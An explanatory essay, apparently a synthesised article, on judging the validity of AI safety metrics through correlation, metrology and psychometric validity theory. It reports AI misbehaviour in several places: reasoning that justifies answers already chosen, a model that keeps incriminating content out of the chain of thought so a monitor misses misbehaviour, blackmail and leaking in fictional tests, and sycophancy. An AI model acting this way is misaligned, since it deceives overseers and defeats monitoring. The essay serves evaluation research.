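# Correlation, Causation and Proof as Evidence for AI Safety Metrics

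## Metrics, properties and three kinds of claim

A metric is a procedure that assigns a number to an AI system or its outputs, such as the share of exam questions the system answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses. People use metrics to learn about some feature of the system, here called the property, such as how well it does mathematics or how dependably it refuses dangerous requests. Validity is the degree to which a metric supports the claim someone uses it to make about the property. Regulators as well as developers now depend on validity. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Measurement to Meaning* that benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule) are among the indicators for classifying models by systemic risk under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act.

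An evaluator can observe some properties directly, such as a system's accuracy on the linear algebra questions in a particular textbook, by setting the questions and marking the answers. Mathematical reasoning is a construct, a property that evaluators cannot observe directly and must infer from indicators, such as results on several problem sets. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) complains that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as capabilities, when users care whether a system can do mathematics.

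A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the evaluator measured. Salaudeen and colleagues give the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score supports the claim that it can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, since the Olympiad problems call for similar techniques. The score gives far less support to the claim that the system reasons about mathematics like a human expert, which goes much further beyond what was measured.

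### Reliability and correlation

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements of the same thing agree. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* (Rudvik and Månsson, 2018) distinguishes two forms of it in medicine: repeatability, which is agreement under identical conditions, and reproducibility, which is agreement when the observer, the time or the laboratory changes. Both matter for language models. Their output is partly random, so a model can score differently on the same questions on two successive days. A second team that gives the model its own instructions may get another score. A reliable metric is not necessarily valid. For example, counting the letters in a model's name gives the same number every time but does not measure the model's safety.

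To check a metric against a property, evaluators often take a number of systems, collect a second measure of the property for each, and calculate how far the two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The result is a correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. The most common version, Pearson's, is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / [√Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · √Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the two numbers for system i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The top line is positive when systems that are above average on one measure tend to be above average on the other. The bottom line rescales the result so that units drop out. A value of 1 means that the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie on a falling one, and 0 that there is no linear trend.

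Pearson's coefficient can understate a consistent relationship if it is curved. Rudvik and Månsson simulated two quantities that always rose together along a curve, and the coefficient was only 0.78. One or two outliers can also change it severely. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, reduces both problems by replacing each number with its rank before applying the formula. Suppose a metric ranks five models, and a second measure gives the same ranking except that the top two models are swapped. With no ties, Spearman's coefficient is 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. Here it is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

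### An efficiency score and a pathology score

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a passage of working in ordinary language, before they answer. They generate this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's efficiency score as the number of correct answers it gives per thousand tokens, counting both the reasoning and the final answer.

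efficiency = 1,000 × (number of correct answers) / (total tokens generated)

They applied it to CogniLoad, a benchmark of puzzles in which the model must track the changing states of several people. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 92% correctly with an average of 6,897 tokens, and OpenAI's o3 answered 89% correctly with an average of 5,869. GPT-5 therefore gave about 0.133 correct answers per thousand tokens and o3 about 0.152, so the slightly less accurate model was more efficient. Across all the models tested on CogniLoad, the rank correlation between accuracy and efficiency was 0.63.

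The counting procedure for this score very nearly defines the property, so anyone can check a claim limited to correct answers and generated text by recounting. Kaiser and colleagues still had to choose how to combine results across questions. They pool all the questions instead of calculating a ratio for each and averaging, because averaging gives too much weight to short, lucky successes. A model that gets one question right in 100 tokens and another wrong in 9,900 has a pooled efficiency of 0.1 and an averaged one of 5. Models also split text into tokens differently, but this matters little. In *OckBench* (2025), a study of reasoning efficiency, token counts for the same text varied by at most 10% across mainstream models. The score is less suitable as a measure of the total resources a model uses, because tokens do not capture energy or elapsed time. Kaiser and colleagues found that rankings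 by time or by processor hours can differ substantially from rankings by tokens.

The second example concerns what the chain of thought is for. Developers read it, or have another model read it, to look for signs of misbehaviour, and this works only if the writing has something to do with how the model reached its answer. It may not. A pathology is a harmful departure from the way a system is supposed to work, and Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, describe one in which the model settles on an answer before it starts writing, or soon after, and then composes a plausible justification. They attribute this to training that rewards correct final answers and gives no reward for deriving them from the reasoning. Imagine, then, a pathology score between 0 and 1, designed so that a higher value indicates reasoning that plays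 a smaller part in producing the answer. (Liu and colleagues compute metrics of this general type by altering the reasoning and recalculating the probability of the answer.)

Recounting cannot settle a dispute here, because a chain of thought that produced the answer and one that had no effect on it can be identical word for word. Liu and colleagues concede that there is "no oracle" for healthy reasoning, that is, no source of correct answers to check against. They used the same model before they deliberately induced a pathology in it as their comparison, which assumes that the original was reasonably healthy. The pathology score also lacks an accepted reference procedure. Medicine has one for insulin sensitivity, whose true value is also unavailable, and physicians can check simpler measures against this laborious infusion test.

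A pathology score can also change for the wrong reason. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained intensively on one format of reasoning may get an inflated metric value just because removing or replacing that reasoning puts the model in an unfamiliar situation. A pathology score therefore needs evidence that it changes with the role the reasoning plays and that format, length or difficulty does not explain the change, whereas the efficiency score needs almost no such evidence.

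### Association, cause and guarantee

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The first question can be hard to answer. For example, "the pathology score works" can mean several things.

| Kind of claim | Wording for the pathology score | Finding that would refute it |
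|---|---|---|
| Association | Among models of this kind, those with higher scores have reasoning that plays a smaller part in their answers. | A large new sample of such models shows no such pattern. |
| Cause | Retraining a model so that its score falls makes its reasoning play a larger part in its answers. | A retrained model scores much lower, and its reasoning plays no larger part than before. |
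| Guarantee | On the questions this model will meet in use, its reasoning plays no part in at most 1% of answers. | The true rate on those questions is above 1%. |

Every finding in the right-hand column is about the property itself, so the score alone cannot establish it. Researchers have to use other evidence to determine what role the reasoning plays.

The reverse causal claim, that the score changes when a developer changes the role the reasoning plays, is easier to support. A thermometer meets this condition because its reading rises when the room warms up. But holding the bulb in a warm hand also raises the reading, without warming the room. Evidence that changing the property changes the metric is therefore not evidence that a developer can improve the property by working on the metric. Testing either direction requires an intervention, a deliberate change to one part of the system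 to see what else changes.

A guarantee can be statistical or, more strongly, a formal proof. A statistical guarantee bounds a failure rate with a stated confidence, provided the assumptions about sampling are true. One bad answer does not refute it, since the bound allows for some failures. A formal proof shows, in steps that can each be checked, that a mathematical model of the system meets an exact specification. If the specification rules out an event, a single occurrence of that event within the conditions of the proof shows that something is wrong.

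An association between the score and the rate, however strong, does not guarantee that a model meets the bound. Suppose three models have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and their reasoning plays no part in 50%, 60% and 70% of their answers. The correlation is a perfect 1, but all three models are far above the 1% bound. This can happen because adding the same amount to every value leaves a correlation coefficient unchanged. Models can also meet the bound without any correlation. If the rate were exactly 0.5% for every model, each would meet the bound, and there would be no variation in the rate for the score to correlate with. An association also does not establish a cause, because a third factor, such as model size, may influence both the score and the rate.

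### Four uses of a metric

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's monitorability, meaning how well a monitoring system can detect its misbehaviour, had fallen relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When developers compare models in this way, they rely on association. The metric has to rank models in roughly the same order as the property would, but nobody needs to know why it does.

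Developers also use metrics to predict behaviour in deployment, which requires an association to keep holding under conditions where nobody has yet checked it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the longer safety document for the same release, reports a test on 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company. Astra and Sol each produced the next step in every task, and a monitor checked the results. It flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). OpenAI treats the result mainly as a signal about risk inside the company, since outside use differs. The monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed rather than better conduct.

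A metric can also steer training. Liu and colleagues suggest building their metric into training so that developers can catch a pathology early and adjust the training. A metric used only as an alarm needs an association with the property that persists as the model changes. If developers reward the model for a better score, or keep whichever training recipe produces one, they rely on the causal claim that the changes that improve the score also improve the property.

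Justifying a release is the most demanding use of a metric, because the decision depends on how often the model will do harm and whether that is rare enough. It calls for a guarantee, or at least a defensible bound. Developers usually offer weaker evidence. OpenAI explained its confidence in releasing Astra, despite the fall in monitorability, by citing evaluations in which Astra respected safety and security restrictions more often than Sol did. This comparison does not establish that Astra is safe enough, since a model can improve on its predecessor and still do harm too often. OpenAI itself cautions that a test with no observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

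### A case of 20 models

The following example and its figures are invented. A developer computes the average pathology score of each of 20 language models on the same set of questions. Independently, a panel of experts reads samples of each model's reasoning and rates how little that reasoning seems to contribute to the answers. Higher numbers indicate a worse pathology on both scales. Across the 20 models, the Pearson correlation between the average scores and the experts' ratings is 0.8.

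The 20 models belong to 6 families, which are groups of models with a common origin, usually different sizes or successive versions of one design. Models in the same family tend to behave alike. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, using 53 models from 31 families, and allowed for the similarity within families when they estimated the uncertainty of their correlations. The invented developer has not done this. The experts saw only the written reasoning, so their ratings are a second metric standing in for the hidden property.

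Because of the 0.8, the developer wants to use the score to choose between two candidate models and to predict how the chosen one will behave with customers. It also plans to reward low scores in the next round of training and to cite the result in the safety case for release.

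## What makes a measurement valid

The hypothetical developer wants to use its pathology score for four purposes, based on one correlation. Metrology, the science of measurement, has the strictest terms for judging whether the score measures anything. They come from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, which the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) publishes for eight international organisations.

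### What metrology requires

A measurement begins with a measurand, the "quantity intended to be measured". Specifying it includes stating the conditions. If the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C and the room is at 23 °C, the rod will be slightly too long and the laboratory has to correct the result. "How little the reasoning contributes to the answer" needs stated conditions before it can be a measurand, since the contribution may depend on the difficulty of the questions, the instructions and the amount of text the model may write. A developer who tests on exam puzzles but wants the figure for customers' questions is also measuring under the wrong conditions, but has no formula for correcting the result.

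To calibrate an instrument, a laboratory first uses it to measure standards whose values it knows with a stated uncertainty. It then uses the relation between the known values and the readings to convert later readings into results. If a scale shows 1,020 g for a 1,000 g reference weight and 2,040 g for a 2,000 g one, its owner divides every reading by 1.02. A result is traceable when a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations links it to a reference, such as the definition of the kilogram, with each calibration adding to the uncertainty.

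Measurement uncertainty is a number, often a standard deviation, that describes the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand, the quantity being measured, given the available information. It covers systematic effects as well as random scatter, so repeating a measurement many times reduces only part of it. One component, definitional uncertainty, comes from limited detail in the measurand's definition, and the total uncertainty can't be smaller than this component. For example, one team might compute a pathology score by deleting a model's reasoning and get 0.30, while another swaps in reasoning from a different question and gets 0.45 for the same model. If the score's definition permits both procedures, adding test questions will not remove the difference.

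JCGM is preparing a fourth edition of the Vocabulary. One proposal was to redefine measurement uncertainty as the doubt that remains after measuring, and two thirds of the about 450 people who gave an opinion at a 2025 webinar supported it. According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the draft that the committee agreed to put to a six-month vote still keeps the existing definition. One of JCGM's working groups has also held a workshop on AI, which concluded that metrologists and AI researchers need a shared terminology.

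The fields could easily misunderstand each other's use of "verification" and "validation". The Vocabulary defines verification as providing objective evidence that something meets specified requirements, and validation as verification in which those requirements are also adequate for an intended use. A laboratory with a sound procedure for measuring nitrogen in water must still validate it for human blood serum. A developer verifies the pathology score by showing that the code follows its documentation and that repeated runs agree to within 0.02. To validate the score, the developer must also show that meeting those requirements makes it good enough for choosing a model, or for justifying its release.

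The efficiency score nearly meets metrology's requirements, because the answer key is a reference for correctness and anyone can repeat the count. Most of the pathology score's problems arise because it has no accepted reference standard. No laboratory keeps a model whose reasoning contributes a known amount to its answers, so the developer cannot calibrate the score or document a chain of calibrations. The developer can report how much the score varies between runs, but cannot estimate how far it is off on average. Metrics for honesty and harmlessness also lack a reference standard. Model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known flaw, can partly replace one if the trained flaw resembles the natural one.

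The type of scale is also uncertain. JCGM classes Rockwell hardness and pain rated from zero to five as ordinal quantities, which people can rank but whose differences and ratios have no physical meaning. The experts' ratings in the invented case are probably ordinal, and the pathology score may be as well. If the score is ordinal, a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 is an improvement, but it doesn't mean that the problem has halved.

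### Four accounts of validity

Psychologists have long worked without reference standards, because anxiety has no standard unit. They have also disagreed for a century about what validity is, as Shepard (2016) acknowledges.

In an influential 1955 paper, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and, in places, to things people can observe. A test gains support when predictions from this network come true. The developer of the pathology score could predict, for example, that scores will be higher on questions the model can answer without written reasoning, and that they will rise when someone trains a model to justify answers chosen in advance. The correlation of 0.8 with the experts' ratings would confirm one more prediction. According to Cronbach and Meehl, a failed prediction could mean that the test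 does not measure the construct, that the theory is wrong, or that the experiment was a poor test of the theory. This is a problem for the pathology score because theories of when a model needs its written reasoning are new, so a developer can always blame the theory for a failed prediction and keep the score.

The psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement about how far evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions people base on a score. *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) argues that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test, and that a simple correlation with some criterion cannot establish it. Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test is too narrow. A pathology score would be too narrow if it detected answers chosen before the reasoning began but missed answers chosen halfway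 through. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the construct also affects the score, as when a history test penalises slow readers. The inflation from unfamiliar formats that Liu and colleagues warn about is another example.

Messick also counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but bad consequences indicate a measurement problem only if they stem from a flaw such as the two above. Suppose a company drops a model because of a high pathology score. The measurement is flawed if an unfamiliar format inflated the score, but not if the model's reasoning really was idle. In that second case, whether to drop the model is a question of policy.

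Michael Kane turned this broad judgement into a procedure. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), he asks whoever proposes a use for a score to write out the argument for it, with every inference and assumption, and then to check whether the argument is complete and plausible. For the pathology score the steps would be roughly these:

1. The number correctly summarises what happened on the test questions.
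2. The model would score about the same on other questions of the same type.
3. Its score on such questions indicates what role its reasoning plays when customers use it.
4. A score this low makes the model acceptable for release.

The case for release needs all four steps. A comparison of two models on questions of the same type can stop much earlier, in line with Kane's principle that more ambitious claims need more support. The 0.8 is evidence mainly for the third step, and only for the questions in the study. Kane's account is useful for showing where an argument is weak, but it lets the developer choose the claim. A developer could claim only that the score predicts the experts' ratings, and validate that without learning much about the reasoning.

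Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this line of development in 2004. They proposed that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's outcomes. They argued that nobody can measure an attribute that does not exist, and that measuring one means that differences in it produce differences in the readings, as heat moves the mercury in a thermometer. Whether a test meets these conditions is, in their view, a fact about the world that does not depend on how much evidence anyone has collected. They concluded that validity is a property of the test, and that validation is the separate activity of finding out whether the test has it. Messick, by contrast, called validity "an evolving property", which can change as evidence comes in.

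On this account, no correlation, however strong, is enough to make a measurement valid. Height and weight are strongly correlated, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Similarly, the developer's correlation of 0.8 could exist without the score measuring what it is meant to measure. For the score to be valid, "the role that reasoning plays in the answer" must be a real feature that differs between models, and those differences must cause the differences in score. The first condition could fail if a model relies on its reasoning for arithmetic but ignores it for questions about law, because there may then be no single amount of reliance for the score to measure.

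Shepard defends the rival definition, which combines interpretation and use. She argues that testers design a test for a particular context, so they should also study whether it is adequate for that purpose. This reply has some force, because a pathology score that responds to the right cause could still be too coarse to support a bound of 1%. A second reply is that people can learn the causal facts only through evidence, so the studies that Borsboom and colleagues would run look much like those of Cronbach and Meehl. Borsboom and colleagues could accept this, since they distinguish validity from validation. A third difficulty is that their definition does not require the attribute to be the only cause of the scores. A score that also reacts to unfamiliar formatting could satisfy it, and users would still need to know how much of the variation comes from the formatting.

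For AI safety metrics, the causal condition seems to be the better test of whether a score measures the property, while Kane's argument seems more useful for deciding how a developer may use the score. A developer can combine them by including the causal condition in the argument as an assumption, such as "differences in the role of the reasoning cause the differences in score". The developer then has to defend that assumption.

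### Five sources of evidence

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, published jointly by the American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), sets out the professional consensus. Like Messick and Kane, it applies validity to interpretations of scores for proposed uses. Sireci and Padilla list the five sources of evidence that the *Standards* recognises. These sources raise the following questions about the pathology score.

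| Source of evidence | Question for the pathology score |
|---|---|
| Test content | Do the test questions cover the kinds of task for which customers will use the model? |
| Response processes | When the reasoning disappears, does the answer become less likely because the model needed the reasoning, or because the input now looks strange? |
| Internal structure | If the pathology is a general feature of a model, do models with high scores on algebra also have high scores on logic? |
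| Relations to other variables | Do the scores agree with other measures of the pathology, and more closely than with the length of the reasoning? |
| Consequences of testing | When developers choose models by this score, do they end up trusting reasoning that they should not trust? |

The developer's 0.8 belongs in the fourth row and covers only half of it. Strong evidence from one source can't replace evidence from another that the claim depends on, but not every claim needs all five sources. For example, a claim that a model solves equations doesn't depend on how it solves them, so it doesn't need evidence about response processes. The pathology score does need that evidence, because it is almost entirely about response processes.

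Psychologists can study response processes by asking people to think aloud while they work. The nearest equivalent in a language model is the chain of thought, but its role is what developers are trying to establish, so they have to look for evidence inside the model or alter the reasoning.

The current edition of the *Standards* dates from 2014, and a joint committee is revising it. AERA and NCME arranged three sessions in 2026 to present the proposed changes and invite comments. The programme of NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) lists the session on foundations, the part that contains the validity chapter, for 10 April.

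### Causes and composites

Evidence about internal structure means different things for different constructs. Some constructs are supposed to cause their indicators. A depressed person sleeps badly and loses interest in work, on this view, because of the depression. The simplest model of such a construct, for two indicators x₁ and x₂, is

x₁ = λ₁η + ε₁  and  x₂ = λ₂η + ε₂

where η is the construct, λ₁ and λ₂ say how strongly it affects each indicator, and ε₁ and ε₂ stand for everything else that does. If all the variables have a standard deviation of 1 and the two ε terms are unrelated to each other and to η, the correlation between the indicators is λ₁λ₂. With effects of 0.8 and 0.7 it should be 0.56. If the indicators turn out to be uncorrelated, at least one of them does not reflect the construct, or the model is wrong.

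A composite runs the other way. People build it from its parts:

C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

with weights w that they choose for a purpose. The Apgar score for newborn babies adds up marks from 0 to 2 for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. The total tells the staff how urgently a baby needs help, and it can do so whether or not the five signs correlate. Leaving one out because it correlated poorly with the rest would be a mistake, since it may be the only sign of trouble in some babies.

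An overall safety score that averages refusals of weapons requests, leaks of personal data and biased answers is best understood as a composite. Low correlations among its parts don't count against it, but its makers should explain the weights. Composites are a problem for Borsboom and colleagues because a total does not cause its own parts. On their definition, adding up the signs in the Apgar score does not measure an attribute of the baby. They can reply that a useful summary need not be a measurement. The pathology score rests on the stronger assumption that one underlying condition produces its values on different questions, so low correlations between types of question would be evidence against it.

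### Validity in AI evaluation

AI researchers have adopted much of this framework, though not always the same parts. Salaudeen and colleagues use five forms of validity: content, criterion (agreement with an accepted standard or a later outcome), construct, external (whether results carry over to other settings) and consequential. They keep these separate, whereas Messick merged them under construct validity. They start from the claim and ask which forms of validity it needs, so an evaluation that fails to support a broad claim can still support a narrower one, which is useful to people who have to work with existing benchmarks.

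Hanna Wallach and colleagues (2025) focus on the steps before scoring. They distinguish four levels: a background concept, which includes all the meanings people give it; a systematised concept, which is one explicit definition; the measurement instrument; and the resulting measurements. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) illustrates these levels with mathematical ability. Software engineers may want to know how accurate a model is in a particular application, while cognitive scientists may want to compare it with human thinking, so each group needs its own definition before it can judge an instrument. The invented case could have the same problem. If the experts rated whether the reasoning looked relevant, and the score reflects whether the answer changes without it, the 0.8 correlation is between measures of two different systematised concepts.

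Many benchmark designers skip this step. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences in machine learning and natural language processing. According to Branford and Kraft, more than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure or no definition at all, and slightly less than half had no justification or evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Branford and Kraft conclude that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The review doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a benchmark without published validation may still be valid, even though its users have no grounds for assuming that it is.

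*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 (81%) cover only risks that their designers had defined in advance, for example with a fixed list of prompts known to get past a model's refusals. Another 33 search for new variants of familiar risks, and 2 look for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. If people read the scores as measures of safety in general, this is what Messick calls construct underrepresentation. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

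Yu and colleagues also found that 166 benchmarks (79%) rely solely or mainly on a pass or fail rate. Such a rate doesn't reflect how bad each failure is or how often the dangerous situation comes up in use. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the grades. Frequency matters because two models could each fail 2% of a benchmark split equally between requests of types A and B, the first by failing 4% of type A and none of type B, and the second by failing 4% of type B and none of type A. If type A makes up 1 in 100 real requests and type B 1 in 10,000, the first model will fail on 4 requests in 10,000 and the second on 4 in a million. Yu and colleagues made a similar calculation with estimates of real prevalence and found that systems with similar scores can differ tenfold in implied risk.

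A pass mark would not fix this unless someone could justify where it is set. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical principles such as fairness and privacy from 257 articles, and found little documentation of which measured values should prompt a change to a design or to a deployment decision. Validation in the metrologist's sense cannot begin without a requirement of that kind.

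Human or automated raters who decide what counts as a failure add another source of error. Raters often agree by luck, and statisticians correct for this with measures such as Cohen's kappa, for two fixed raters:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If two raters each call 90% of reasoning samples healthy, they would agree on 82% of samples by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of only 0.17. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. Caban picked the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold across the field.

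A high kappa would not show that the expert panel's ratings in the invented case are valid. Caban points out that raters who all see the same distorted material can agree perfectly on a wrong answer. A model that writes convincing justifications would mislead all the experts in the same direction.

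## What a correlation shows and how far it reaches

Across the 20 models in the invented case, the pathology score and the experts' ratings have a correlation of 0.8. This is strong evidence that the two are related. If they were unrelated, and the models were independent of one another, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur in only about 2 of every 100,000 samples.

The developer can also predict ratings from the score by fitting a straight line to the data. The typical error is then √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the ratings, or 0.6 times when r is 0.8. If that standard deviation is 10 points, about 95% of models fall within 20 points of the average rating, but within about 12 points of the rating predicted from their score. Someone choosing between two models has more use for knowing how often the model with the higher score also has the higher rating. If scores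 and ratings follow a joint normal distribution, this happens in a proportion 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of randomly chosen pairs, or about 80% when r is 0.8.

A fairly high correlation across models can still give an imprecise prediction for a single model. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 across 34 models between scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The 95% prediction interval for one model's GPQA score was ±16.2 percentage points. For a model that solves 80% of the coding tasks, that interval runs from 71% to past the maximum score of 100%.

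Several scores together can predict much better than one. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled only 23% of the table of models and benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained over 90% of the variation among models on the benchmarks they shared. From a model's scores on five benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos could predict its other published scores with a median error of 3.9 points.

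### Beyond the sampled models

A correlation's reference distribution is the range of models and behaviour over which it was measured. A developer who applies the correlation outside that range assumes that it still holds, and sometimes it does. For example, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for 27 newly released models with a median error of 4.8 points, using five known scores for each model and a table of other results that predated its release.

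Other methods do worse on new models. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) covers methods that estimate a model's result on a full benchmark from a few of the benchmark's questions. When the researchers fitted these methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest 30%, all but one did worse than averaging the results on a random sample of questions. Forecasts that are accurate in one period may also be less accurate in the next. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) repeated the same kind of forecast for successive half-year periods and found that the size of the errors varied substantially. All this evidence concerns capabilities. A pathology score has a further problem if developers train models to lower it, because those models may be unlike any in the original sample.

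A correlation can also shrink within its reference distribution if the models of interest are unusually alike. If their scores have a fraction u of the original spread, and the straight line and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation becomes

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

A correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.55 among models with half the spread. The developer's two candidate models have presumably both passed earlier rounds of selection, so the score may separate them less well than the 80% figure suggests.

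### Twenty models or six

Twenty models are a small sample. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval by converting r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

z is roughly normally distributed, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). For r = 0.8, z is 1.099, and with 20 models the standard error is 0.243. Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives 0.623 and 1.574, which convert back to correlations of about 0.55 and 0.92.

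This calculation treats the 20 models as independent observations, but they come from 6 families. If the models within each family are near copies, the developer has in effect observed only 6 cases. The standard error then rises to 0.577 and the interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.98, so the developer can no longer rule out a correlation of zero. Real families probably lie between these extremes, and an effective sample size of 10 would give an interval from 0.34 to 0.95.

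There is good evidence that related models behave alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture were more likely to agree in this way. Researchers can account for this without guessing an effective number of independent models. They draw whole model families at random, with replacement, and recalculate the correlation. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results. With only 6 families, even that range is rough.

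*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily a small sample can mislead. The study tested up to 22 models on benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones, and AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task the model will carry out. Among the first seven models, those better at recognising harmless records were less safe on AgentHarm (a rank correlation of −0.64), which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Even with all 18, leaving out a single developer's models could shift the correlation to as low as −0.22 or as high as 0.39.

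### Capability as a confounder

Testing more models of the same kind would narrow the interval but wouldn't explain the correlation. The correlation could come from a confounder, a third factor that influences both the metric and the property. General capability is an obvious candidate. Capable models may score high on the metric because their answers stay the same when their reasoning is altered, and experts may rate them highly because they write tersely.

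Partial correlation estimates how closely two quantities move together once the straight-line effect of a third is removed from both:

r(xy·c) = (r(xy) − r(xc) r(yc)) / √[(1 − r(xc)²)(1 − r(yc)²)]

Here x is the score, y is the ratings and c is capability. Suppose capability correlates 0.9 with the score and 0.85 with the ratings. The numerator is 0.8 − 0.765 = 0.035, the denominator is 0.230, and the partial correlation is about 0.15. Even if the 20 models are independent, its 95% interval runs from −0.32 to 0.57. For two candidates of equal capability, the score would then do little to predict which one the experts would rate worse.

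The adjusted correlation of 0.15 doesn't prove that the score is useless. If capable models really rely less on their written reasoning because they can find the answers without it, the adjustment removes some true differences in the property. The calculation can't separate these from a misleading influence of capability on both measurements. It also doesn't account for confounders that nobody measured, which is why researchers turn to interventions.

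*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this problem prominent. It gave each of 26 chat models a capability score, a weighted sum of the model's results on standard benchmarks, with the weights that best captured the differences between models. It then calculated the rank correlation between that score and the results on each of a range of safety benchmarks, all scored so that higher meant safer.

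| Benchmark | What a higher score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives better-rated answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Discriminates less between groups of people | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts designed to defeat its refusals | −0.31 |
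| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Has less hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. They warned of "safetywashing", in which a company presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. But a benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still measure safety, since some safety properties may improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that such properties need less dedicated research because they will probably improve anyway. Their sample is also too small to support fine distinctions. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low, but with 26 models the approximate interval around 0.4 runs from 0.01 to 0.68.

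Later work supports the warning but makes it harder to assign each benchmark a fixed correlation with capability. Wang and colleagues measured capability with two tests of knowledge and reasoning. Among 21 models, the more capable ones were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking in fictional scenarios, and the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44. Among 40 models it was −0.16, though the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real change. When each developer's models were analyzed separately, the correlation was positive for some developers and negative for others. The correlation therefore depends on which models are included, and evaluators need to recalculate it as new ones appear.

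### Measures of the same property and of different ones

The invented score correlates at 0.8 with another measure of the same property and at 0.9 with a measure of a different property, capability. Psychologists would be troubled that the second correlation is higher. A case for the score needs both convergent evidence, which shows that it correlates strongly with other measures of its property, and discriminant evidence, which shows that it correlates less strongly with measures of other properties.

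In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, which shows whether different measures of the same trait correlate more strongly than measures of different traits. A researcher measures several traits, each by several methods, and tabulates all the correlations. For example, the traits could be honesty and refusal of harmful requests, and the methods could be multiple-choice questions and free responses.

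| | Honesty, multiple choice | Honesty, free response | Refusal, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, free response | 0.70 | | |
| Refusal, multiple choice | 0.30 | 0.15 | |
| Refusal, free response | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

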